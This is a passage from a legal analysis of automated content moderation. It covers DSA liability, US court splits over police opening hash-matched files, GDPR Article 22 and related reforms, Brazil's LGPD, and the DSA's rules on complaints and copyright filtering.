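A platform's liability for a post can depend on whether a person has looked at it. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a company that hosts users' posts is not liable for an illegal post if it has no actual knowledge of it, or if it quickly removes or blocks the post after learning of it. In a claim for damages, the company can also lose this immunity if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent and did nothing.

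A platform may lose its immunity if a reviewer opens a post that plainly threatens to kill a neighbour and leaves it up. It is less clear whether the platform would lose its immunity if software flagged the same post and no one reviewed it.

The DSA does not define actual knowledge. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention that a company can acquire it through its own investigations or through notices precise enough for a diligent company to identify and assess the illegal content. Article 7 adds that a company doesn't lose its immunity solely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, diligently and in good faith.

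The EU's Court of Justice dealt with similar questions under an older directive, whose wording on this point the DSA largely keeps. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it accepted that a company can become aware of illegal offers through its own investigation, and it judged awareness by what a diligent operator would have realised. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that a platform's knowledge must concern specific illegal content, and that YouTube did not acquire such knowledge merely by using technology to detect possible copyright infringements.

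So a platform does not know about everything its software scans, but neither judgment decides whether a flag on a particular post is enough to give it knowledge. The answer probably depends on how much the flag reveals. If a file exactly matches one that the platform's staff have already found to be illegal, the platform would struggle to argue that a diligent company would not have realised the file was illegal. A score of 0.6 for hate speech is much weaker evidence, especially since platforms' rules often forbid things that the law allows. For the same reason, a reviewer can look at a defamatory post and still not know that it is illegal if he or she checks it only against the platform's rules.

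The risk of losing immunity gives reviewers a reason to remove posts when in doubt. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer who is still unsure should use the same 67% threshold as a platform with no reviewers. If the risk of a lawsuit raises the loss from a missed violation from 5 to 20, that threshold falls to 33%. A platform could avoid this particular risk by having no one review posts. Article 7 only partly removes the incentive to do so, because it protects the search for illegal content but not a decision to leave that content up after finding it.

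### When US police open a file that no employee has viewed

US law also uses the phrase "actual knowledge". Companies don't have to scan for child sexual abuse material, but once they have actual knowledge of it, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. Judge Pan (2026), in *United States v. Johnson*, describes how Google's staff check some matches before reporting them, while its software reports others without anyone looking. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that no one at the company has looked at.

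The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, police can generally repeat that search without a warrant but cannot go beyond it. In the Supreme Court case *Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package and found white powder. A federal agent could look again without a warrant because it was virtually certain he would find nothing else of significance. In an earlier Supreme Court case, *Walter* (1980), employees of a company that had received boxes of film by mistake read the labels and held a film up to the light, but couldn't make out what it showed. The FBI then watched the films on a projector, which went further than the employees' search.

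The federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a circuit, disagree about which case a hash match resembles. In *Reddick* (2018) and *Miller* (2020), the Fifth and Sixth Circuits compared it to the opened package. They reasoned that the police learned nothing new from opening the file, because an employee had once viewed the same image and matching is almost perfectly accurate.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and the Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. In *Wilson*, nobody at Google had opened the defendant's email attachments. The officer who opened them described them in detail in his search warrant applications, so he had learned more than he could have from the match alone. Both courts also stressed that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. When Google's employees first classified the images, they looked at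 someone else's copies, so the defendants' own files were still unopened.

The split has widened in 2026. In the Fourth Circuit case *United States v. Lowers*, Google's software had matched all 156 files in an account, and Google's staff had opened 31 of them. A detective then opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant, and the court held that this was an unreasonable search. She could presumably have opened any of the 31 without a warrant, although they came from the same account and were in the same report.

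Four months later, Judge Newsom (2026), writing for the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Brillhart*, took the opposite view and answered the other courts' arguments. He wrote that a hash differs from a label describing what is in a box, because software computes the hash from the file's contents. In his view, the company's search need not be as detailed as the police's, as long as it covered the same file. He also reasoned that the match creates a personal link to the suspect, because it shows that the file an employee once classified is now in the suspect's account.

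The Wisconsin Supreme Court also required no warrant in *State v. Gasper*, decided in January 2026. Software had matched a 16-second video on Snapchat, and a state analyst was the first person to watch it. Five of the seven justices joined the majority opinion, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). Justice Dallet agreed that the evidence was admissible, but Courthouse News reports that she thought the majority had misapplied the private-search doctrine and weakened the Fourth Amendment.

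| Case | Did police need a warrant? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| *Reddick*, Fifth Circuit, 2018 | No | Yes |
| *Miller*, Sixth Circuit, 2020 | No | Yes |
| *Wilson*, Ninth Circuit, 2021 | Yes | No, and the court vacated the conviction |
| *Maher*, Second Circuit, 2024 | Yes | Yes, because the police had acted in good faith |
| *Gasper*, Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2026 | No | Yes |
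| *Lowers*, Fourth Circuit, 2026 | Yes | Yes, because its link to the illegal search was too weak |
| *Brillhart*, Eleventh Circuit, 2026 | No | Yes |
| *Johnson*, D.C. Circuit, 2026 | Left open | Yes, because a magistrate judge had told the police they needed no warrant |

The split has therefore made less difference to defendants' outcomes than one might expect from reading the opinions. Of the four courts that required a warrant or assumed it was necessary, only the Ninth Circuit excluded the evidence.

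Newsom's argument for treating a match as if an employee had looked at the file depends heavily on accuracy. He cites a guide for judges that puts the chance of two different files sharing a hash at less than one in a billion. But that figure doesn't account for the possibility that the person who classified the first file was wrong. Meta's software could recognise the Colombian cartoon, but the list it used contained a mistake. In *Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit noted that it had no evidence of how accurate Google's reviewers were, or of how often Google's software matched two different files. It held that the government had to prove the technology reliable, whereas in *Miller* the Sixth Circuit had left it to the defendant to show that the technology was unreliable.

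The argument from accuracy is even weaker when the match is inexact. In *Johnson*, Google's tool could flag a video if any part of it matched a known one, even in a slightly modified version. Pan knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and declined to do so. The court in *Gasper* may have accepted one. A detective testified that the software, PhotoDNA, compares pieces of a file for similarity, and NCMEC had matched the video to "visually similar files". The majority does not seem to have considered that this might make the match less certain.

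Prosecutors have also argued that users give up their privacy when they accept terms that allow the company to scan their files. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument, comparing users to hotel guests, who expect housekeeping to enter their rooms but not the police. Newsom called it a close question and did not decide it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phones' location records. *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud*, a law-firm note on Mondaq, suggests that the Court's reasoning could extend to other data in the cloud. That would help defendants show that the Fourth Amendment protects their files, but it would not settle whether a hash match removes that protection.

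Where police need a warrant, companies can remove that need by having staff view each file before reporting it. That would expose more reviewers to some of the worst material online, and Google alone sent 547,875 reports in 2020. Alternatively, police can apply for a warrant based on the match. In *Maher*, the court thought that the match "may well have established probable cause for a warrant", as quoted in Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th*. A magistrate judge then provides the friction that Crootof and colleagues describe, without anyone at the company having to view the file.

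Gasper has asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) listed his petition for the justices' conference of September 28.

Even a ruling for the police on hash matches might not cover classifiers. In *Brillhart* an employee had once viewed the same image, and Newsom expressly left open whether a private search needs any human involvement. When a classifier flags a new image, the police may have no earlier human judgement to rely on. Even if the classifier's scores are calibrated, an image with a score of 0.95 has a one in twenty chance of being lawful, so it is hard to call its illegality a virtual certainty.

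## How data protection law draws the line

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to most content moderation because a post usually belongs to somebody's account. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so platforms have to comply even if no user invokes the right.

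The scope of Article 22 does not quite match the distinction between computer-automated and computer-assisted decisions. It usually excludes automated decisions with minor effects, such as the removal of a single comment, but it can include a decision that a person approved if that person had no real influence on the result.

### A comment, a video and an account

Software might delete one user's comment, stop another's video from earning advertising money and close a third user's account, each time because a score passed a threshold. Article 22 applies to each of these decisions only if all three of its conditions hold.

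| Condition | Deleted comment | Demonetised video | Closed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision about a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Based solely on automated processing | Yes, if nobody had a meaningful part in it | The same | The same |
| Legal or similarly significant effect | Usually not | Yes, if the creator depends on the income | Usually |

In *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats the automated removal of a video as a decision about the user who posted it, though a platform might object that it judged only the content. The ICO's reason is that the software analysed that user's personal information.

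Whether the decision is solely automated depends on how the platform made it, not on the sanction. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, relies on guidance from 2018 to judge this. As quoted in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), that guidance requires review by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision", and a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". These requirements rule out nominal review and resemble Wagner's criteria of agency and qualification.

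The third condition depends on the user as well as the sanction. Under the 2018 guidance, a decision is significant if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact or, at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination. Losing one comment about a football match does none of these, but losing a comment could be significant for a candidate answering an accusation the night before an election.

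The ICO gives the example of a creator whose main income comes from videos. When software removes one of them, the loss of income makes the effect significant. Demonetising the video would cause much the same loss, even though the video stays up. Neither sanction would be likely to have a significant effect on someone who earns €3 a month from videos.

Closing an account is the clearest case. It can shut a person out of the place where they work, sell things or keep up with friends, often for a long time. It also ends the user's contract with the platform, which is a legal effect, so closing even a rarely used account might qualify.

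Minor sanctions can also add up to a significant one. If software deletes ten comments, records a strike for each and closes the account at the tenth, the closure is a solely automated decision with a significant effect, even though no single deletion had a significant effect.

A platform therefore needs information about the user to tell whether Article 22 applies. In the ICO's example, the service has a mechanism for identifying which of its automated decisions affect users this much. That mechanism needs more personal data, such as how much of a creator's income comes from the service. A platform that would rather not collect such data could give everyone the protection that the law requires only for significant decisions.

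### When software may still decide

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision with significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Consent is of little use in moderation. The ICO thinks users are unlikely to give it freely, and collecting it may be impractical. A platform could not realistically let people opt out of having their posts checked.

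The contract exception is more promising, because users accept a platform's rules when they sign up. The ICO says it may cover automated enforcement of those rules if automation is more than just useful, though it need not be absolutely essential. A platform facing 1.5 million copies of a video of a massacre can easily argue that it needs software to decide. The argument is weaker for account closures, if there are few enough for people to review.

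If a platform relies on consent or a contract, it must let the user obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. In all three situations, the platform must tell users that it makes such decisions, give them meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the likely consequences.

The right to human intervention is a right to have a decision reviewed afterwards. That review can come too late for a post like the breast cancer picture from Brazil, which Facebook restored after the campaign had ended.

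Article 22 has a stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion and political opinions. A platform may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it must add safeguards. Moderation software can hardly avoid sensitive data. A picture of mastectomy scars reveals something about the user's health, and a post checked for hate speech may reveal its author's religion.

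### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known in court as OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scores worked but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

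In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

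The Court worried about a gap in people's protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might owe her one, but it usually would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A similar gap could arise in moderation when a platform buys scores from an outside supplier. If the supplier decides why and how to use people's data, as SCHUFA does, its score might count as a decision, and the supplier would then have to comply with Article 22. But many suppliers only process data on a platform's instructions, in which case the platform keeps the main responsibility.

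If the platform both built the classifier and employs the reviewer, users have only one company to ask, so the gap that worried the Court is much smaller. The EDPB's draft nevertheless applies the Court's phrase here, and would consider a decision on whether to remove a post solely automated if the reviewer "draws strongly" on the system's recommendation. This goes further than the judgment, in which the Court had to decide whether a score was a decision, not whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

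### The reviewer who nearly always agrees

The Court did not say how much reliance is too much, but its finding about low scores and refused loans could suggest that a high rate of agreement is enough for Article 22 to apply. On that reading, if a reviewer confirms 98 of every 100 removals that a classifier suggests, the removals would be treated as automated despite the review. The same would be true whenever people review the suggestions of an accurate classifier. A platform could then avoid Article 22, without helping users, by using a worse classifier or by telling reviewers to reject one suggestion in ten at random.

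A better test is whether the moderator would have reached the same decision without the classifier's suggestion. A lender can't see whether a stranger will repay a loan, so it has to rely largely on a score and a few other facts, but a moderator can look at the post itself. If the post is an obvious threat, the moderator and the classifier may agree simply because both are right.

The blind second reviews described earlier can help show whether a reviewer agrees with the classifier or relies on it. If colleagues who don't see the classifier's suggestions remove only 75 of the same 100 posts, that would be strong evidence that the reviewer draws strongly on those suggestions.

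These figures describe a reviewer's habits, but when a user contests a single removal, the platform needs a record of whether the reviewer opened that post, how long they spent on it and what reason they gave. A three-second review of a ten-minute video would be difficult to defend, however good the reviewer's overall figures were.

If the review fails this test, the removal can still be lawful, but only if one of the exceptions applies and the platform provides the safeguards, just as it would have to with no reviewer. This largely answers Wagner's worry that companies could avoid legal duties by adding a person who changes nothing. Under the EDPB's reading, adding such a person does not remove those duties, at least where a regulator or a court can find out how the review really worked.

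### Symbolic involvement in Amsterdam

Dutch courts examined how such reviews worked in practice in a case involving Uber. The company had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud, and it said its staff had investigated each case. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained its staff's qualifications. Because losing the account also meant losing work, the appeal court treated the closures as automated decisions under Article 22 and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about them.

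Uber lost on this point because evidence was missing, not because the court had proof that the staff did nothing. Only Uber knew how they had worked. A platform that wants its reviews to count therefore has good reason to keep records of them, including examples of reviewers overruling the software.

The Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to the social network X in July 2024. X had made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find after its systems linked one of his posts to child sexual exploitation. The court held that this was a solely automated decision and that it significantly affected him because he used the account professionally. It ordered X to give him information about the decision.

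The ruling applies Article 22 to a milder sanction than the one in the Uber case, since X had neither deleted Mekić's posts nor closed his account. It matters for other shadow-bans, but it is a first-instance judgment. The outcome also depended partly on how Mekić used his account, so someone who posts holiday pictures for twenty friends might not succeed with the same argument.

### The EDPB on moderation and error rates

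The EDPB's guidelines are not binding law, but national authorities are likely to follow them when enforcing the GDPR. In the September 2025 draft, the EDPB was cautious about how many removals Article 22 covers. It said it was "possible" that some removals of allegedly illegal content significantly affect users, and asked platforms to look at both the consequences and the degree of human involvement.

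In the draft, the EDPB was firmer about mistakes, warning that automated detection can wrongly link people to abuse, damage their reputations when a platform suspends their accounts, and restrict lawful expression. It called the error rates of some technologies, such as pattern recognition, rather high, and added that even a low rate can produce many errors on a very large platform.

The point about scale is sound, but the description of the technology is too broad to be very useful. The draft supports that description mainly with assessments of a proposed law on child sexual abuse material. A single description can't cover both exact matching, which hardly ever picks the wrong file, and a hate speech classifier.

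Error rates matter under the GDPR even when a person makes the final decision. The EDPB treats errors as a risk to fairness and to the accuracy of personal data, and these principles apply whether or not Article 22 does. If software wrongly labels a user as a likely abuser and a reviewer then clears the user's post, the label may stay on the account and influence the next decision.

Platforms have other duties that apply whether a person or a computer decides. They need a legal basis for processing users' data. In its draft, the EDPB considers "legitimate interests" the most suitable basis for voluntary searches for illegal content. To rely on it, a platform must show that no less intrusive method would work as well and that users' rights do not outweigh its interest. It will probably also have to do a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people concerned,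 before it starts.

The EDPB adopted the final version on 17 September 2026 and announced it four days later. The consultation drew 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations (EDPB, 2026). One criticism was that the draft applied Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content. In response, the EDPB recognised content moderation in the final version as a matter of substantial public interest and accepted that the Digital Services Act provides suitable safeguards for users.

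This makes it easier to justify automated decisions about illegal content under the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The draft had already suggested this for content that users report. The mention of substantial public interest may matter more, because Article 22 also requires such an interest for decisions based on sensitive data. It should help a platform whose software processes information about an author's religion when removing illegal hate speech.

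The change is in the guidelines' section on notices of illegal content, so it gives less support to a platform that automatically removes lawful posts, such as nude pictures, under its own rules. The platform may still have to show that automating those decisions is necessary for its contract with the user.

Article 22 may also cover decisions about how widely a post spreads. In the summary of the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB leaves open the possibility that showing particular content through a recommender system can be a "decision", notably when it can have serious consequences. The passage concerns the people who see the content, but if choosing what to show someone can be a decision about them, then hiding a person's posts from everyone else can presumably be a decision about that person, as it was for Mekić.

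The industry association DOT Europe thought the draft risked "creating more uncertainty than clarity", while European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, wanted it to be stricter. In its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025), EDRi welcomed the warning about error rates but argued that the EDPB had concentrated on fitting two sets of procedures together, when it should first have asked whether some of the processing was compatible with fundamental rights at all.

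EDRi argues that platforms should not presume automated moderation to be necessary when it creates new risks of error, discrimination and self-censorship. This is a fair objection to a platform that justifies automation only by the number of posts, but the comparison should also include the risks of human review. Necessity is easier to show for copies of a known terrorist video than for jokes that a classifier flags as insulting.

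EDRi also maintains that human oversight is impossible when a system's operators can't understand its logic, and that such oversight cannot comply with the GDPR. EDRi is discussing recommender systems, but applying its argument to moderation would have large consequences, because hardly anyone can fully explain why a language model gave a particular answer. The argument seems too strict as a general rule, since a reviewer can judge a post, and an auditor can measure a model's error rate, without knowing how the model works. It is stronger when the platform has to explain an automated removal to the user, who can't learn from an error rate why their own post was removed.

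### The UK's examples and its 2025 reform

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, and the ICO has applied Article 22 to moderation in more practical detail than the EDPB. In one ICO example, a system removes every post it classifies as violence with a confidence score above a set level. Nobody looks at the posts, so these decisions are solely automated.

In another example, a tool removes links that exactly match entries on a list of web addresses where people have found child sexual abuse material. The ICO does not consider this solely automated. People decided what the material was and what should happen to it before the tool ran, so in the ICO's view the tool makes no decision. Perceptual matching is more likely to involve automated decisions, because the software has to determine whether two files are similar enough.

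Under the definitions used here, both systems make computer-automated decisions because nobody judges the new post before the software acts. As with hash matching, this matters most for content whose meaning depends on who posts it and why.

Even in the ICO's example, the earlier human judgement can go out of date, because the page behind a web address can change after a person has checked it. If the owner of a hacked website removes the illegal images and restores the old pages, the tool will keep deleting links to a site that is now harmless. The ICO says only that exact matching "won't necessarily" be solely automated, so it may still count as solely automated in such cases.

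The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in UK law. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

The definition changes little, because the ICO already described solely automated decisions as those "taken without any meaningful human involvement". The Act also does not specify how much reviewers can agree with a classifier before their involvement stops being meaningful. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment when deciding that question, but it does not bind them, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU.

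The reform mainly changes what a company may do once a decision counts as automated. If the decision uses no sensitive data, the company no longer needs a contract, a law or consent to justify leaving it to software. It must still tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. A video platform can therefore demonetise a creator automatically without first showing that automation is necessary, as long as the creator can ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

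Stricter limits remain for significant decisions based entirely or partly on sensitive data. This could be a large exception to the new freedom in content moderation. Software that closes accounts for religious hatred may well need special justification because it has to analyse what people say about religion, whereas software that closes them for spam may need none.

The ICO has not fully updated its moderation guidance to reflect the Act. In July 2026 the guidance carried a notice that all the Act's data protection provisions were in force, but below it the ICO still told platforms to find an exception under the old Article 22. A platform that follows the guidance will often do more than the new law requires. The examples remain useful for deciding whether a system is solely automated, since that test has barely changed.

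### The Commission's proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The new Article 22 would list the situations in which companies may use solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

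This would help platforms with the account closures discussed above. A user can currently argue that automation was not necessary because the platform had enough staff to review such cases, but that argument would fail under the proposal. The platform would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, and the user could still ask for a person to review it afterwards.

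The package would also change the definition of personal data, which could affect moderation. According to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor strongly opposed the new definition in February 2026, warning that it would significantly narrow the concept. Article 22 protects people only when a company processes their personal data, so a narrower definition could by itself reduce the article's reach.

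In mid-2026 the package was still a proposal. Parlamentní listy's *ÚOOÚ*, a press release from the Czech data protection authority, reports that the EDPB discussed it as a proposal with the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath. The EDPB repeated that it welcomed several of the changes but that lawmakers should not adopt the new definition.

### Brazil's review without a person

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, gives people the right to request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing, but the reviewer does not have to be human. The original 2018 law required review by a natural person. The government removed that requirement before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a version of it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision.

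The Brazilian right covers more decisions than Article 22, because a decision only has to affect the person's interests. A user could plausibly invoke it over a single deleted comment, which would usually be too minor in the EU. But Brazilian law does not forbid such decisions, and a company can answer the request with a second automated check.

A second pass through the same classifier would not help the user. A different model that also processes the caption and the conversation might detect a mistake within seconds, while the user may wait weeks for a human reviewer. But if the second model also fails to detect the mistake, Brazilian law gives the user no right to human review.

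Under the law, the user can ask the company for clear information about the criteria behind the decision. If the company refuses because of trade secrets, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. An audit could reveal a repeated error, such as a nudity classifier removing pictures of breast cancer symptoms, but it would not by itself restore any user's post.

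## How platform and content laws draw the line

The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a platform remove a post, reduce its reach or close an account without a person judging the case first. But the platform must tell the user about the automation and involve people if the user complains. The DSA's limits on automation depend on the stage a case has reached, whereas those in Article 22 of the GDPR depend on how much a decision affects someone. The DSA's rule on complaints therefore protects the author of a deleted comment as well as the owner of a closed account.

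### From the terms of service to the complaint

Suppose software removes the photograph of the street fight. Its author could first have learned about the software from the platform's terms of service. Article 14 requires the terms to describe how the company moderates content, including its use of algorithmic decision-making and human review. A general description is probably enough, so the author may learn that the platform uses both but not which one handles pictures of violence.

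If another user reports the photograph as illegal, Article 16(6) requires the platform to decide on the report in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way. If the platform uses software to process the report or decide on it, it must tell the person who sent the report that it did so. Someone who reports a breach of the platform's own rules, such as a ban on gore, has no such right under Article 16.

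After the removal, the person who posted the photograph should get a statement of reasons. Under Article 17(3)(c), the statement must disclose whether software detected the photograph and any use of automated means in deciding to remove it. The Act therefore treats detection and decision separately. But it does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being automated, so a platform might call a removal a human decision even if someone reviewed the photograph for only three seconds.

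Article 12 also requires platforms to give users a means of contact that does "not solely rely on automated tools", as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The person who answers does not need to have any power over the removal. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that X had breached both articles in the case of Danny Mekić, whose account X had made harder to find.

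Article 20 gives the photographer six months to complain, free of charge. Husovec (2024) argues in *Fair Moderation Process* that the platform has to keep the photograph for that long, because otherwise it could not reverse its decision. A user whose report the platform rejected can also complain. Complaints can concern removals, reduced visibility, lost income and suspensions but, in Husovec's reading, not labels and warnings.

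The Act requires people to be involved only when platforms decide complaints. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to make these decisions under the "supervision" of suitably qualified staff and not "solely on the basis of automated means".

| Stage | Duty concerning automation | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service, Article 14 | Describe algorithmic decisions and human review | All online intermediaries |
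| Report of illegal content, Article 16(6) | Tell the person who reported it if software handled the report | Companies that host users' content |
| Statement of reasons, Article 17(3)(c) | Disclose automated detection and automated decisions | Companies that host users' content |
| Complaint, Article 20(6) | Have qualified staff supervise the decisions | Online platforms, except small companies |

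These differences can leave a user without a complaint procedure. A cloud storage company that closes an account over a private file must give reasons, but it does not need a complaint system under Article 20, because it stores the file without distributing it to the public. Husovec gives the example of a content delivery network, which speeds up other firms' websites. If it scans its clients' sites for child abuse images, it must describe this in its terms, but the DSA does not require it to explain individual decisions or hear appeals.

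### What "supervision" requires

Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to look at every complaint. According to a Verfassungsblog post (2025), Article 20 requires a human case handler at the complaint stage. Griffin and Stallman (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argue that staff can supervise the system without judging each complaint.

Griffin and Stallman rely partly on recital 58, which explains the purpose of Article 20. According to Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 58*, complaint systems must meet conditions ensuring that they "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Griffin and Stallman point out that this phrase refers to the systems, not the complaints. The word "supervision" also fits their reading, since someone who supervises work does not usually do all of it.

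Their reading is harder to reconcile with the rest of Article 20(6). The phrase "not solely on the basis of automated means" applies to decisions on complaints, and rejecting a complaint that nobody has read seems to be a decision based solely on automated means. The wording also resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, under which occasional checks on a system would not count as human involvement in each decision.

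Griffin and Stallman also argue that reviewing every contested decision would be impractical. They note that in three months YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. If users contested 3% of those comments, roughly the rate at which YouTube users appealed video removals in 2020, YouTube would get about 35 million complaints. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 580,000 hours, or the work of about 1,200 full-time reviewers for the three months. That would be expensive but possible for a company of YouTube's size. The number of complaints would probably be much lower, since many of the comments were presumably spam, and Article 23 requires platforms to suspend processing complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones.

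They object more strongly to the quality of such one-minute reviews, and they expect that giving overworked moderators more cases would lead to more rubber-stamping. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid staff of policy experts who check representative samples of decisions and correct the systems that made them. These reviewers would need to understand what triggered a flag, and their feedback would help the software avoid repeating mistakes.

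The two approaches correct different mistakes. If a platform gets 100,000 complaints and experts check a random 2,000, a user whose breast cancer picture was wrongly removed has a 2% chance of having a person look at it. In the Colombian police cartoon case, people reviewed individual appeals and got nearly all of them right, but the cartoon stayed in Meta's matching bank. Supervising the bank would have done more for the users who never appealed.

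A platform could have software sort complaints and draft answers, and have a person with the authority to overrule the software read each complaint before the platform rejects it. Experts could separately audit samples. This seems a safer way to comply with Article 20(6) than supervision alone, although the Act does not describe any particular arrangement. According to Husovec, a platform must at least respond properly to the user's objections. A language model can write a response that looks proper without addressing them, so meeting this standard also requires someone to check the response against the objections.

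Griffin and Stallman argue that people facing the most serious sanction, losing all access to a platform, should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and discuss the decision, with possible exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. Husovec agrees to a limited extent that stronger sanctions should come with stronger procedures. Article 20(6) makes no such distinction, so a platform that offers human appeals only for account closures must still supervise its decisions on deleted comments.

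Enarsson (2025) writes in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* that the EU's Court of Justice has not yet given clear guidance. She also observes that the DSA shifts part of the responsibility to users, who have to ask for a human review. If they don't complain, their case never reaches the stage at which the Act requires human involvement.

### The Commission's cases on complaints

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions, because users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. According to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, Commission officials said they had received hundreds of complaints about Meta's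 platforms, and that people whose Facebook page Meta had blocked had great difficulty appealing.

Human review is less useful when the appeal form has no room for an explanation. The reviewer has the same post that the software assessed and may be unable to tell that it belongs to a health campaign or quotes someone else. The platform also cannot respond to a user's objections if the user has nowhere to write them.

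On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to implement them, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, in The Brussels Times, reports that users who complain will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from reports of rule violations, and users will reach the form for illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

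These changes should give whoever decides a complaint better evidence, but they do not determine whether a person decides it. The Commission accepted the commitments without a final finding that Meta had broken the law, so the case does not settle what Article 20(6) means. If Meta breaks the commitments, it can be fined under the DSA, which sets a maximum of more than €12 billion for a company of its size, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

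News reports differ on whether this part of the case is over. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission also adopted two closing decisions in the same proceedings because the conditions for continuing were not met. TechCentral.ie reports that the proceedings will close after Meta makes the changes. The two reports may be describing different parts of the case. Other investigations of Meta continue, including one into the visibility of political content.

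Like Meta, the shopping site AliExpress has made such commitments. The Commission made them binding in June 2025, and they include changes to the site's complaint system.

### Copyright

The EU has stricter rules for some kinds of content. Under Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, large video and music platforms are liable for infringing uploads unless they have a licence or have made their best efforts to get one and to keep out works that rights holders have identified. In practice, this means filtering uploads automatically. Article 17(9) requires a complaint procedure and makes decisions to block or remove uploads "subject to human review", which is more direct than the DSA's "supervision". The review still usually happens after the decision, when a user complains.

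Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the provisions that lead to filtering. The Court refused in April 2022 (case C-401/19). It accepted that platforms with very large numbers of uploads depend on automatic recognition tools, but held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require platforms to block uploads if doing so would require them to assess independently whether the content is lawful.

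A filter may therefore block an exact copy of a film more easily than a parody that uses two of its scenes. The right to complain is an additional safeguard and does not excuse a filter that blocks thousands of parodies. The quality of the first automated decision is thus a legal question, whereas Article 20 of the DSA mainly regulates what happens after that decision.

Germany's law implementing the directive is more specific. Platforms must decide complaints within a week and have impartial natural persons make the decisions, which avoids the dispute over "supervision". The law also presumes certain uploads lawful, so platforms generally may not block them automatically. One example is a video that combines up to 15 seconds of a film with other material, if it uses less than half of the film. The 15-second limit works like a threshold set by lawmakers instead of the platform.

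### Terrorist content

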